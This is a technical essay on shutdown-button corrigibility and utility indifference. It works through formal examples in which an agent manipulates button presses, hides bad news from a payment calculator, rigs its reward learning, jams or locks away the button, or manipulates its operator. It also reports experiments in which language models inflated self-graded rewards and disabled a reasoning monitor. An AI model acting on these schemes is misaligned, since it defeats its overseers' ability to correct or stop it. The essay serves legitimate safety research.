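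| What the agent does | Total on heads | Total on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every toss | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Reports nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports only heads | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent would therefore give up as much as 2.5 points for control of the reports. Once it has seen how the coin landed, it would give up as much as 5 points to hide tails from the calculator or to make sure heads is reported to it.

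### What a missing report reveals

The gain disappears if the calculator is given the agent's policy and uses it correctly. If the agent reports only heads, a missing report means tails, so the total should be 0 and the average falls back to 5. Similarly, if the agent presses the button only on tails, the press itself reveals tails.

This holds for any policy, as long as U_N depends only on facts that the press doesn't affect. Let s be the data the calculator has after a press. If it correctly works out the average U_N given s and the agent's policy, then

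```
E[score; policy]
   = P(not Press; policy) × E[U_N | not Press; policy]
   + P(Press; policy)     × E[U_N | Press; policy]
   = E[U_N; policy]
```

The second line contains no s because correct estimates average to E[U_N | Press; policy], however much data they use. Hiding data changes which presses bring a high payment, but not the average payment.

A comment exchange under Armstrong's post *Double indifference is better indifference* discusses an extreme case, in which an AI builds a helper and then goes to sleep, so it observes nothing more. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, all equally likely, and can make one paperclip from each unit. It presses the AI's button if it receives 5 units or fewer. The commenter feared that the bonus would be 8, the average without a press, which would give the AI 8 overall. Armstrong explained that his formula averages over presses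 that the random event blocks. The helper presses only after receiving 1 to 5 units, so the bonus is 3, and the AI expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, the true average. The formula takes account of what a press reveals about the material, even though the sleeping AI can't see it.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove a similar result for people. Someone who knows an assistant's policy and the rules of the situation can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what they see. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of some software, and the assistant removes the versions that won't work. The person can tell from the list which versions work only if they know the assistant's policy. The assistant here shares the person's goals, but the result about calibrated beliefs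 doesn't depend on its motives.

This depends on knowing the agent's policy. Emmons and colleagues note that a calibrated guess about the policy is enough to keep beliefs calibrated, but an agent that hides bad news can still profit. Suppose the calculator assigns equal probability to two policies, reporting only heads and never reporting. If no report arrives, the probability of heads is one-third, so the total is 3.33. An agent that reports only heads then averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.33 = 6.67, while one that never reports gets 3.33. If half of all agents follow each policy, the calculator's beliefs are calibrated and the average across agents is 5, but those that report only heads still get more than that on average.

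Even when the calculator has the agent's exact policy, the agent isn't indifferent once it has seen the coin. Suppose the agent presses the button on every tails, and the programmers also press it on 10% of tosses for unrelated reasons. One in eleven presses then follows heads, so the correct total after a press is about 0.91. The agent averages 5, but after heads it would give up as much as 9.09 to stop the programmers from pressing. Giving the calculator the result of the toss solves this, because the total after heads is then 10 with or without a press.

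The calculator also has to allow for what the agent can do with its extra information. Suppose U_N is 10 if the agent calls the coin correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has seen the coin, so it can be sure of 10. A calculator without the result might consider only a single call, which is worth 5 whether it's heads or tails. The agent would then lose 5 points if the button were pressed. The calculator should instead work out the best call for each result and average the scores, which gives 10.

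Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that when an AI knows things a person doesn't, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. This can happen without any payment, even if the AI shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. Better communication never lowers their expected joint score, but a limited channel can make the AI defer to the person less often.

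### Wrong beliefs and rough estimates

In the 2014 discussion, So8res imagined a second agent whose payment depends on the first agent's expectations. He thought it would probably exploit any expectations it knew to be wrong, but hadn't had time to work out how. The coin is a simple case. Suppose the first agent believes heads has a 90% chance, while the second knows the coin is fair. The second agent gets 9 if the button is pressed before the toss and an average of 5 if it isn't, so it causes a press. If the first agent instead puts heads at 10%, a press brings only 1, so the second agent guards the button.

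An agent can also look for errors to exploit. Suppose the first agent greatly overestimates the chance that the lottery ticket from the earlier example wins the million, putting it at one in a thousand. The second agent buys a ticket and has someone press the button before the draw. The bonus is calculated as if the ticket were worth 1,000, so the second agent scores 999 after paying 1 for it.

Limited computing power creates the same opportunity. In the same discussion, lackofcheese asked whether an agent that could only estimate the payment would make systematic errors that led to pathological behaviour. Even errors that cancel out on average can cause trouble. Suppose a calculator's estimates are 2 points too high half the time and 2 points too low half the time. An agent that can tell when the estimate is too high will cause a press only then, gaining 1 point on average.

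Armstrong and O'Rourke require the calculation to use the agent's beliefs, even where they differ from the truth. This rules out calculating one agent's payment from another's expectations. It also rules out the calculator that hasn't seen the coin, since the agent's probability of heads after the toss is either 1 or 0.

The requirement also rules out handing the calculation to a trusted outside expert who is better informed than the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that heads has a 90% chance. An accurate expert would pay for prospects worth 5, but the agent expects 9 without a press, so it would give up almost 4 to prevent a press. To make the agent indifferent, the payment has to match what the agent expects, even if the agent is wrong.

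### Rewriting the estimator

If the payment uses the agent's own probabilities, an agent that can edit itself may edit them. Suppose it knows that someone will press the button before the toss, and a clean shutdown is worth 3 on U_S. With correct beliefs about the coin, it gets 3 + 5 − 3 = 5. If it first installs an estimator that is certain of heads, it gets 3 + 10 − 3 = 10. The agent can make this choice without believing that the coin will land heads, as long as it foresees that the new estimator will set the payment.

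False beliefs may lead to bad decisions later, but the larger payment can outweigh the resulting losses. *example of double indifference* adds a bet on tails that an agent with correct beliefs would accept. The agent still installs the estimator that assigns probability 1 to heads, even though it would then turn down the bet.

The proposed fix is a second payment when the agent changes estimators. It subtracts the later payments that the new estimator will produce and adds those the old one would have produced. In the example, the agent loses 10 − 3 and gains 5 − 3, so its total is 5 whether or not it changes estimators. The agent still has a reason to keep an accurate estimator for its other decisions, and to adopt any better one it finds. The second payment must also cancel any later payments of the same kind, because otherwise the agent could damage its beliefs early to collect compensation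 for repairing them.

None of this is necessary if the estimators are "sequentially unbiased", which means that the average of the next estimator's estimates, as predicted using the current estimator, equals the current estimate. An estimator that changes only by learning from evidence meets this condition, but replacing the agent's current estimator, which gives heads a probability of 50%, with one that always gives 100% violates it.

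### What counts as a press

The agent can also manipulate the list of observations that make up Press. Suppose the agent uses the 2015 formula and its first action is to add "button up, coin tails" to the list. Every tails world now counts as a press, so the average over the remaining worlds is 10. The agent gains as much as it would from the arm, but it doesn't touch the button.

Karl's payment removes this incentive, since a tails observation is worth 0 whether or not it is on the list. But the problem returns if the bonus depends on what would have happened if an observation had not counted as a press. In reply to So8res, Armstrong asked what that would mean, and whether it meant that whoever wrote the list had decided differently that day.

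He showed why this matters with two deals. Suppose the agent is certain to observe a press, and someone offers it a deal that costs 1 point of U_N:

- Under the first deal, the agent gets 2 points back if it doesn't observe a press.
- Under the second, it gets 2 points back if its observation isn't on the list.

So8res's proposed version of the bonus is calculated as if the observation were off the list. Under the first deal, the agent would still observe a press in that imagined case, so it expects −1 and refuses. Under the second, it expects −1 + 2 = +1 and accepts, but the observation is actually on the list, so it loses the point.

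So8res tried to make the definition precise by splitting each observation into a label, "press" or "no press", and everything else, including the sight of people pressing the button. The bonus would then change only the label. An agent built this way turns down deals that depend on what people do but accepts deals that depend on the label. He conceded that people could blackmail it by promising great things in the imagined case. Designers could try to make the agent act as if nothing else depended on the label, but he thought this would be very difficult and "horribly hacky".

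### When looking can pay

An agent might also try to raise its payment by choosing what evidence to gather. If its estimates are correct, this can't work. Suppose a sensor reads the hidden coin correctly 80% of the time. A heads reading raises the agent's expected U_N from 5 to 8, a tails reading lowers it to 2, and the two readings are equally likely, so the average is still 5. For any claim h and any observation o that the agent may or may not make,

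```
P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o)
   = P(h and o) + P(h and not o)
   = P(h)
```

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected evidence. To profit from looking, the agent needs a rule that treats good and bad news differently. For example, if a missing reading leaves the calculator's estimate at 5 and the agent can delete tails readings, its average payment rises to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. If it takes three readings and reports only one heads reading whenever it gets at least one, it has a reading to report 74% of the time, and the average rises to 7.22.

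An agent with a fixed goal can have a legitimate reason to gather information, because it may help the agent choose better actions. Information never has negative value for such an agent, since it can ignore what it learns. But information can have negative value if it determines the agent's goal. Armstrong's example is an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks which is right, people will say "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids asking.

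Armstrong first proposed that the agent's actions must not change the average probability of each goal, but this condition is too weak. Suppose the goal is either cake or death, and the agent can produce three of one or only one of the other. Each is equally likely to be the easier one, and the agent will find out which before it acts. If it doesn't ask about its goal, it produces three of the easier thing and scores 1.5. If it knows that people will answer "the harder one is right", asking leaves cake and death equally likely on average but reduces its expected score to 1, so it still avoids asking. Armstrong's stricter condition is that the agent's actions must not change the average probability of a goal given any fact, such as which thing is easier.

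### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop these ideas for agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximise it. They define two properties of a learning process:

- **Uninfluenceable.** The environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.
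- **Unriggable.** From any history onwards, the average reward function that the agent ends up with is the same whatever it does.

If R is a reward function and m is a possible environment, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

```
P(R | history) = sum over all m of P(R | m) × P(m | history)
```

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. What the child believes about the parents determines which property the process has.

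| What the child believes | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on their answer | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, the average is half banker and half doctor whoever the child asks, but the choice of parent still affects the answer when the parents disagree. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, no single reward function is correct, because the child would accept either answer.

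A process can therefore be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, white and black each have a 50% chance of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent can likewise profit from a press with a fixed probability if it can choose which coin the press depends on.

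An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable process. However, the matching process may use strange rewards. For the child, it uses one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents say banker, and an equal mix of the two rewards when they disagree. Processes with the same averages also lead to the same best behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule out the chess player losing on purpose.

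Unriggable processes do prevent an agent from choosing an action that is certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn. An agent with a riggable process may choose such an action. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 rather than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Similarly, the compensated agent accepts a loss on both heads and tails to build the arm.

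To test these predictions, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents 1,000 times in each version of a small grid world. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father is one square from the start, and the mother is two squares away. An agent that hasn't asked anyone values the two careers equally. In the table, the true score is calculated using the mother's answer as the correct one.

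| Parents' answers | What the agent learns to do | Score it expects | True score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward changes only if it hears her say it, so it wastes time asking. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the agent picks the more convenient source and follows the wrong goal in a quarter of cases for each of the two ways the parents can disagree.

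A shutdown button makes these properties hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, and a button lets them do that. Compensation is meant to remove the incentive to rig the process, but it leaves the process itself riggable. And as *Learning values versus indifference* points out, an indifferent agent has no more reason to preserve the learning process than to preserve its button.

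### Recent experiments on agents that control their own evaluation

A learning system that can influence its own evaluation can earn a high reward while performing badly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), language models graded their own answers. When the grades set the reward, the reward rose close to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, reward and accuracy stayed correlated. The inflation therefore came from the models' control over the reward, not from self-evaluation alone.

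*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave agents in a grid world an internal reward, then added an action that reset it without penalty. All 20 training runs solved the task without the reset, but only 4 of 20 did with it, and agents that had the reset typically used it more than 45 times per episode. The high reset count could result from long, failed episodes, so the fall in successful runs is the stronger evidence. Neither experiment involves a compensating payment, but both show agents learning to exploit a score they can influence.

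*Corrigibility Transformation* tries to prevent this by changing when the agent gets its reward. A predictor estimates how well an action would turn out if the agent rejected any change to its goal. The agent receives that estimate as its reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so if the action alters the predictor, it does so too late to affect the reward. The agent also ignores later rewards, so it has no reason to alter the predictor for next time. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to tamper, even if the agent has mistakenly learned to value the reward itself.

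In one of its experiments, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, although they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

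The predictor creates a new risk, because if it is trained to be accurate, it may steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. The proposed solution is to have two predictors compete, so that neither gains from influencing which action the agent chooses.

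## Setting the button by hand in the agent's calculations

Karl's payment never asks what would have happened without a press, so it fails when people react to one. The 2015 paper suggested counterfactual reasoning as a repair but gave no formula. Soares, posting as So8res, had supplied one in October 2014 while tidying up lackofcheese's version of Karl's idea:

```
U = U_N + E[U_S | do(Press)]        if o is not in Press
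U = U_S + E[U_N | do(not Press)]    if o is in Press
```

After a press, the agent scores its actual U_S plus the U_N it would expect with the button up. Without a press, it scores its actual U_N plus the U_S it would expect with the button down. It calculates the expected term by setting the button by hand and leaving everything upstream unchanged. Its actual second action can't change that term, so it still obeys the button.

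### The arm keeps half its value

Suppose again that a clean shutdown is worth 3 on U_S, however the coin lands. Setting the button to "up" by hand leaves heads and tails equally likely, so the agent adds 5 to its score whenever the button is pressed.

```
watch:  0.5 × (10 + 3) + 0.5 × (0 + 3) = 8
arm:    0.5 × (10 + 3) + 0.5 × (3 + 5) = 10.5
```

Every outcome includes the 3, so it makes no difference to the choice. Without the 3, watching is worth 5 and building the arm is worth 7.5. Under the 2015 formula the arm was worth 10, so the intervention halves the gain from building it, from 5 to 2.5. The agent would still give up as much as 2.5 points to build the arm.

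The intervention gives the right average for the coin, but the agent collects this average only after tails. On heads it keeps the actual 10, and on tails the arm replaces an actual 0 with an imagined 5.

The size of the remaining gain follows from the covariance used earlier. If the press has no effect on U_N, then, leaving out the constant U_S,

```
E[score; a1] = E[U_N] − E[U_N × Press] + P(Press) × E[U_N]
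             = E[U_N] − Cov(U_N, Press)
```

Under the 2015 formula, the gain was −Cov(U_N, Press) divided by P(not Press). The new formula drops the division, so the new gain is the old gain multiplied by the probability that the button is not pressed.

This makes the most extreme schemes much less valuable to the agent. The lottery player who presses the button unless the ticket wins used to value the plan at 999,999. Now a losing ticket is worth only the plan's average, −0.9, so the plan is worth about −0.8 and the agent doesn't buy the ticket. The agent that wrecks a warehouse on tails now gets 10 on heads and −45 on tails, an average of −17.5, so it leaves the warehouse alone.

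But the formula helps very little when presses are rare. The agent with a 10% chance of a 1,000-point windfall that would horrify its programmers into pressing the button has a true average of 190. With the programmers as they are, it now expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 190 = 109, so it would give up as much as 81 points to stop them from objecting, compared with 90 under the 2015 formula. This is a serious weakness, because people will probably press a real shutdown button only occasionally.

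### Leaving the coin as it landed

The rest of the gain disappears if the agent first takes account of what it has observed and then changes the button. This turns the intervention into a counterfactual expectation. If the coin landed tails, it would still have landed tails with the button up, so the agent adds 0.

```
arm:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
```

The same calculation works for any first action. In worlds without a press, the actual U_N is already the U_N with the button up. In worlds with a press, the agent's estimates are right on average if its beliefs are. Therefore, again leaving out U_S,

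```
E[score; a1]
   = P(not Press; a1) × E[U_N | not Press; a1]
   + P(Press; a1)     × E[U_N if the button were up | Press; a1]
   = E[U_N | do(not Press); a1]
```

The agent's calculation no longer includes the chance of a press or any link between the press and the coin. The method also works when people react to a press. Karl's agent jammed the button because people would lock it out of its tools after a press, which cut its prospects from 10 to 2. With the counterfactual payment, the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and would get only 9 by jamming it.

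The drawback is that the agent ignores everything a press does to U_N. It would accept the bet that creates one paperclip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is, because the bet is worth 1 with the button up. The impossibility proof shows that an agent that is always indifferent cannot avoid some bad bets of this kind.

The repair is close to what the commenters had proposed. Just before the rewrite, lackofcheese had asked for an agent that is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on "conditional on the same actions and observations", and Karl's bonus also used the actual observation. The rewrite dropped this dependence on the observation. So8res later explained that the agent should use its model of the world "as it was before making the observation", which returns the coin's odds to 50:50.

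For agents that run for more than three steps, he suggested one correction for each partial history. Each correction keeps the earlier observations and changes only the latest. If the agent sees tails one step before the press, the correction sets the bonus to 0 and the arm is worth 5. If it learns of the toss and the press at the same moment, the arm is worth 7.5. The agent therefore has a reason to look away from the coin until the arm has acted.

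### A promise that never comes due

An agent that imagines a different button is also vulnerable to offers about the imagined case. Armstrong described a deal in which the agent gives up 1 unit of U_N for a promise of 2 units if its observation isn't on the list of presses. He called this blackmail, though he said there was probably a better word. So8res responded by splitting each observation into a pair (P, R) and having the agent set only the label P by hand.

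The split protects the agent only if the promise depends on the physical button. Setting P to "not pressed" cuts P off from its causes, so in the imagined case people still press the button and the promise pays nothing. But an intervention changes whatever P causes. If an outsider can read P and promises to pay when P is "not pressed", the agent expects −1 + 2 = +1 and accepts.

The outsider never has to pay, because P actually reads "pressed". They could therefore promise 1,000 units instead of 2, and the agent would pay almost 1,000 for the promise. Leaving the rest of the observation unchanged doesn't fix the problem, since Armstrong's own calculation left it unchanged and still came to +1.

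Armstrong considered two fixes, but neither became a worked-out design. He first wondered whether a random process could erase part of the list that defines a press, to give the imagined case a real cause, but he wasn't sure. After So8res conceded the problem, Armstrong considered forbidding deals that exist only because of how the agent's algorithm works. He thought a strict rule would be too rigid and asked whether a probabilistic one might work.

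### Using no actual outcomes at all

The arm exploits Soares's formula because the formula mixes actual and imagined outcomes. Jessica Taylor's design uses only imagined ones. Carey and Everitt call it causal indifference and write the instruction as H, with H = 1 for carrying on and H = 0 for shutting down. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

```
E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]
```

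where R_N and R_S play the parts of U_N and U_S. The agent sees the instruction before its second action, so the best plan is to pursue R_N after H = 1 and R_S after H = 0. In the coin example, the total is 5 + 3 with or without the arm. The arm may press the button on tails, but neither term counts the outcome of that press.

The following figures leave out the constant U_S. Watching is worth 5 with a fair coin and 0.1 if heads has a 1% chance.

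| How the agent scores itself | Arm, fair coin | Arm, heads at 1% | Wrecking a warehouse on tails, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 formula | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Soares's formula, coin reset to even odds | 7.5 | 0.2 | −17.5 |
| Soares's formula, coin as it landed | 5 | 0.1 | −45 |
| Causal indifference | 5 | 0.1 | −45 |

The last two rows match because the derivation above also turns the U_S half of Soares's formula into E[U_S | do(Press)] when both halves take account of the observation. The agent's expected score then equals the sum that causal indifference maximises.

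In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor gets the same effect with a weighted three-sided die. With a tiny probability, the die activates a hidden mechanism that holds the button up, and with the same probability it activates one that pushes the button down. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent scores U_N only in the first case and U_S only in the second, so the die has already settled the button's state in every world the agent cares about. John Wentworth and David Lorell's 2024 design uses do() differently, giving each of two negotiating subagents its own fixed setting of the button.

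Taylor's agent prepares for shutdown, unlike the 2015 agent. It gives weight to U_S before anyone presses the button, as lackofcheese's agent does, so it has a reason to fit its helpers with shutdown switches. Taylor also expects the agent to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed, because only then will it know which goal to pursue.

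### What the guarantee assumes

Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for causal indifference, Proposition 17, about policies they call shutdown instructable. Such a policy has three properties:

- **Obedience.** If H is 0, even by intervention, the agent and all its subagents are certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The person always asks for a shutdown when, given what they know, it would be better for them.
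- **Caution.** Shutting down leaves the person's expected utility at or above a neutral level of 0, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

In Proposition 17, R_S is a penalty of k for failing to shut down. If at least one obedient policy exists and, once k is large enough, every policy that causal indifference favours ensures vigilance and is cautious, then some value of k makes the agent choose a shutdown instructable policy. Such a policy never gives the person an expected utility below 0.

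The proof uses a penalty large enough that any disobedient policy scores lower than any obedient one. Suppose R_N always lies between −100 and 100, and every disobedient policy has at least a 1% chance of staying on after an instruction to shut down. With k above 2 × 100 / 0.01 = 20,000, a disobedient policy scores less than 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −100. An obedient policy incurs no penalty and scores at least −100, so the agent obeys.

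Their result for utility indifference, Proposition 16, needs more and delivers less.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Assumed for every plan the agent favours | Assumed for every plan the agent favours |
| Caution | Every possible policy must be cautious | Only the favoured policies must be |
| Obedience | Must remain possible after any first action the agent favours | Must be possible under at least one policy |
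| Instructions | Each must have some chance of occurring | No such condition |
| Result | Obeys the instructions that actually occur | Also obeys an instruction set by intervention |

The condition on obedience matters most. Suppose the most profitable first action is to build helpers that nobody can shut down. A utility-indifferent agent builds them, and by the time the instruction comes, no second action can stop them. A causally indifferent agent would incur the penalty k for building them in the worlds where H is 0, so it avoids doing so if it has an obedient alternative.

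Neither proof shows that the agent will keep the person vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption and give an example in which it fails for both methods. An operator has an even chance of wanting the agent shut down. They ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation also earns the agent a small, unrelated reward, and both kinds of agent choose to manipulate. The causally indifferent agent sets the instruction by hand in its calculations, so it sees neither benefit nor harm in silencing the operator, and the small reward is enough to make it choose manipulation.

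Carey and Everitt also point out that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. What people know affects the instruction they give, but the intervention removes that effect from the agent's calculations.

The designers can choose where in the causal chain to intervene. In the 2014 discussion, the commenter V_V imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, which the agent takes apart to make paperclips. If the designers intervene on the button, the arm is upstream of the button, so the agent can dismantle it without loss. If they intervene on the programmers' request, the agent needs the arm to carry the request to the button, so it has a reason to look after the arm.

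### What a press no longer reveals

People usually press a shutdown button for a reason, so a press is evidence that something has gone wrong. An agent that sets the button by hand in its calculations ignores this evidence, so it may prepare for the wrong kind of shutdown.

Suppose a factory develops a dangerous fault in 1% of runs, and people press the button only when there is a fault. The agent can install a cooling valve, which makes a shutdown go 50 points better on U_S if there is a fault, or a dust cover, which makes it go 50 points better if there isn't one. Each costs 1 point of U_N. With H set by hand, a fault is no likelier than usual:

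```
valve:  −1 + 0.01 × 50 = −0.5
cover:  −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5
```

The agent installs the cover, which will never be useful, and leaves out the valve, which would help in every real shutdown. If the agent calculated the U_S term by conditioning on a press, the valve would be worth 49 and the cover −1. But conditioning would bring back the incentive to manage the news, since the agent could raise the U_S term by arranging for the button to be pressed when shutdown goes well.

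Taylor's agent also accepts bad bets, because it wrongly treats the button's state as independent of whether people meant to press it. Suppose the programmers are equally likely to decide for or against a press, and someone offers the agent a bet in which it gains 11 if the button fails to match their decision and loses 10 if it matches. With the button up by intervention, the agent calculates a 50% chance of a match and values the bet at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so it accepts. But the real button practically always matches the decision, so the agent almost always loses 10.

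Taylor thinks this problem has the same cause as the danger that the agent will stop people from using bombs after the button fails. The agent ignores nearly all the worlds that might actually occur, so it has strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Taylor would prefer a form of indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but isn't sure there is one.

Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on may be catastrophic. An agent that updates on it should raise its estimate of that risk, and many such agents would then want to shut down without compensation.

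Thorstad is discussing agents in general, and his argument is weaker for an agent with a mistaken U_N. In the factory, if a fault would also ruin production, the news of a press gives the agent a reason to stop even by its own standard. But if its output horrifies people and still scores well on U_N, their alarm gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that his argument could fail for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents has to defend that assumption. The shutdown button is meant for these agents, so its design can't rely only on what the agent learns from a press. Causal indifference avoids this problem because R_S makes the agent shut down regardless of what it has learned. Its drawback is in how the agent plans before then.

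### Intervening on what people want

In 2021, a LessWrong user called tailcalled proposed moving the intervention back from the button to the people who might press it. *Stop button* defines B as the event that the button goes down and the AI then shuts down, which we can count as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. V is the AI's original, possibly unsafe, goal. The AI maximises

```
U = B_s + V_f
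```

Here B_s is the value B would have if a person tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if nobody tried. The AI needs a working button to score on B_s, so it has a reason to keep the button within reach. It has no reason to change anyone's mind about pressing, because both terms set by hand whether anyone tries to press it. The coin-and-arm trick also fails, since V_f is 5 with or without the arm.

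However, the relative size of the two terms matters. Suppose V is worth 1,000 and there is a 0.2% chance that something other than a person, such as a falling box, will press the button and stop the work. Disabling the button raises V_f by 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 and lowers B_s by only 1, so the AI disables it. When a commenter worried about mistaken readings of the button, tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the two utilities against the harm from errors. Carey and Everitt's large penalty k is one way to do that.

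Another flaw, acknowledged in the post, is that the AI has no reason to connect its other machines to the button. If the AI shuts down while its drones kill everyone, it still scores high on both terms. This flaw comes from the definition of B, not from the intervention. Carey and Everitt count the system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too, so under their definition the active drones would trigger the penalty.

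Soares doubted that the AI would respect a real wish to stop it. He imagined humans begging the AI to shut down while it locks the doors to the button. The AI's reason is that they want this because of what it has done, and it cares only about wishes that come from an intervention. In reply, tailcalled said the AI would train in a simulated world where people either try to stop it or don't, whatever it does. An AI that locked the doors would fail whenever the simulation made people reach for the button, so training would discourage locking them.

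Much of the argument that followed in *Stop button* was about whether the AI would frighten people to find out which case it was in. If they reach for the button, it should shut down, and if they don't, it can safely pursue V. In response, tailcalled said that frightening people would reveal nothing, because nothing the AI does in the simulation affects what they want.

At one point the proposal let people change their minds partway through. Soares modelled this with two coin tosses. The first fixes what people want at first. The second, at some unknown later time, fixes what they want from then on and also decides which goal counts. If the wait for the second toss has a half-life of a year, there is about a 0.6% chance that it has happened within three days. A request to stop on the third day is therefore almost no evidence of which goal counts, and the AI resists. After twenty years, the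 AI would be almost certain that the second toss had happened and would take the request seriously. To avoid this, tailcalled redefined the cases so that either nobody ever tries to press the button or someone tries at some point.

Soares's strongest objection was that real people do react to what an AI does. A capable AI would notice this as soon as it left the simulation, and its goal would then depend on a variable that didn't seem to exist. tailcalled admitted underestimating this problem, but still expected a neural network to learn an exception for this one kind of human behaviour. I think Soares's argument is stronger, because a more capable AI is less likely to keep believing something that everything else it knows contradicts.

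He viewed the idea more favourably once he had separated it from the training method. Suppose an AI is certain that people's desire to shut it down follows a random course that the AI can't affect. It should shut down if that desire ever passes a threshold, and pursue V otherwise. Such an AI sees no benefit in deceiving people about its aims. But anyone could take its money by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts frighteningly. As tailcalled put it, someone could offer the AI $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down, and the AI would think the money was easy to earn.

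Soares compared tailcalled's design with an unpublished one that he and his colleagues already knew. In both, a hidden variable determines whether the AI ought to shut down. In the unpublished design, the AI doesn't treat the button as evidence about that variable and just switches goals when the button is pressed. In tailcalled's design, a press is evidence about the variable, so the AI wants to keep the button, but it also has to believe that nothing it does can cause a press. Soares thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it", though it did little to make him expect a satisfying solution.

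## Judging by what would have happened under a default course of action

The agent in tailcalled's design has to believe that nothing it does can change whether people want to stop it. Armstrong has proposed two fixes that don't need this false belief. The agent knows it can sway people, but it scores itself by the decision they would have made if it had followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing. It gains nothing by swaying them, because its score doesn't depend on what they actually decide.

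### Gerrymandering between two goals

Both repairs are for agents with two possible goals. A comment under *Double indifference is better indifference*, the post that proposed a second payment for agents that rewrite their own probability estimates, shows how such an agent can manage the news. Suppose an AI makes paperclips unless someone presses a button that switches it to staples. It receives between 1 and 10 units of material, all equally likely. It then has a chance to press the button itself, and afterwards it makes one object from each unit. To stop it favouring either goal, its designers give each a fixed weight of one-half:

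```
score = 0.5 × E[paperclips | goal is paperclips]
      + 0.5 × E[staples | goal is staples]
```

If presses have nothing to do with the amount of material, both averages are 5.5 and so is the score. But suppose the AI presses the button only when it receives 10 units. It then has 10 units in every world where it makes staples, and an average of 5 in the worlds where it makes paperclips:

```
0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5
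```

The AI still makes 5.5 objects on average, but it acts as though it had an even chance of receiving 10 units. The commenter called this gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing voting districts to favour one party. The AI can do slightly better by pressing on only a few randomly chosen tens. The paperclip average then still includes most of the best worlds, and the score approaches 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.75.

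The only remedy the commenter knew was to set the goal by hand so that both averages cover all ten amounts. Armstrong replied that his method doesn't use fixed weights. It calculates the compensation separately for each amount of material, as Karl's does for each observation, so an AI that presses at 10 units gets only what it would have scored with 10 units anyway. Its expected score is 5.5 however it uses the button.

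### A lottery ticket and a swayed choice

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a similar example with a lottery. An AI doesn't yet know whether its goal will be u or v, because people will choose later, with an even chance of each. The AI holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

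```
people choose u:  0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0        = 0.1
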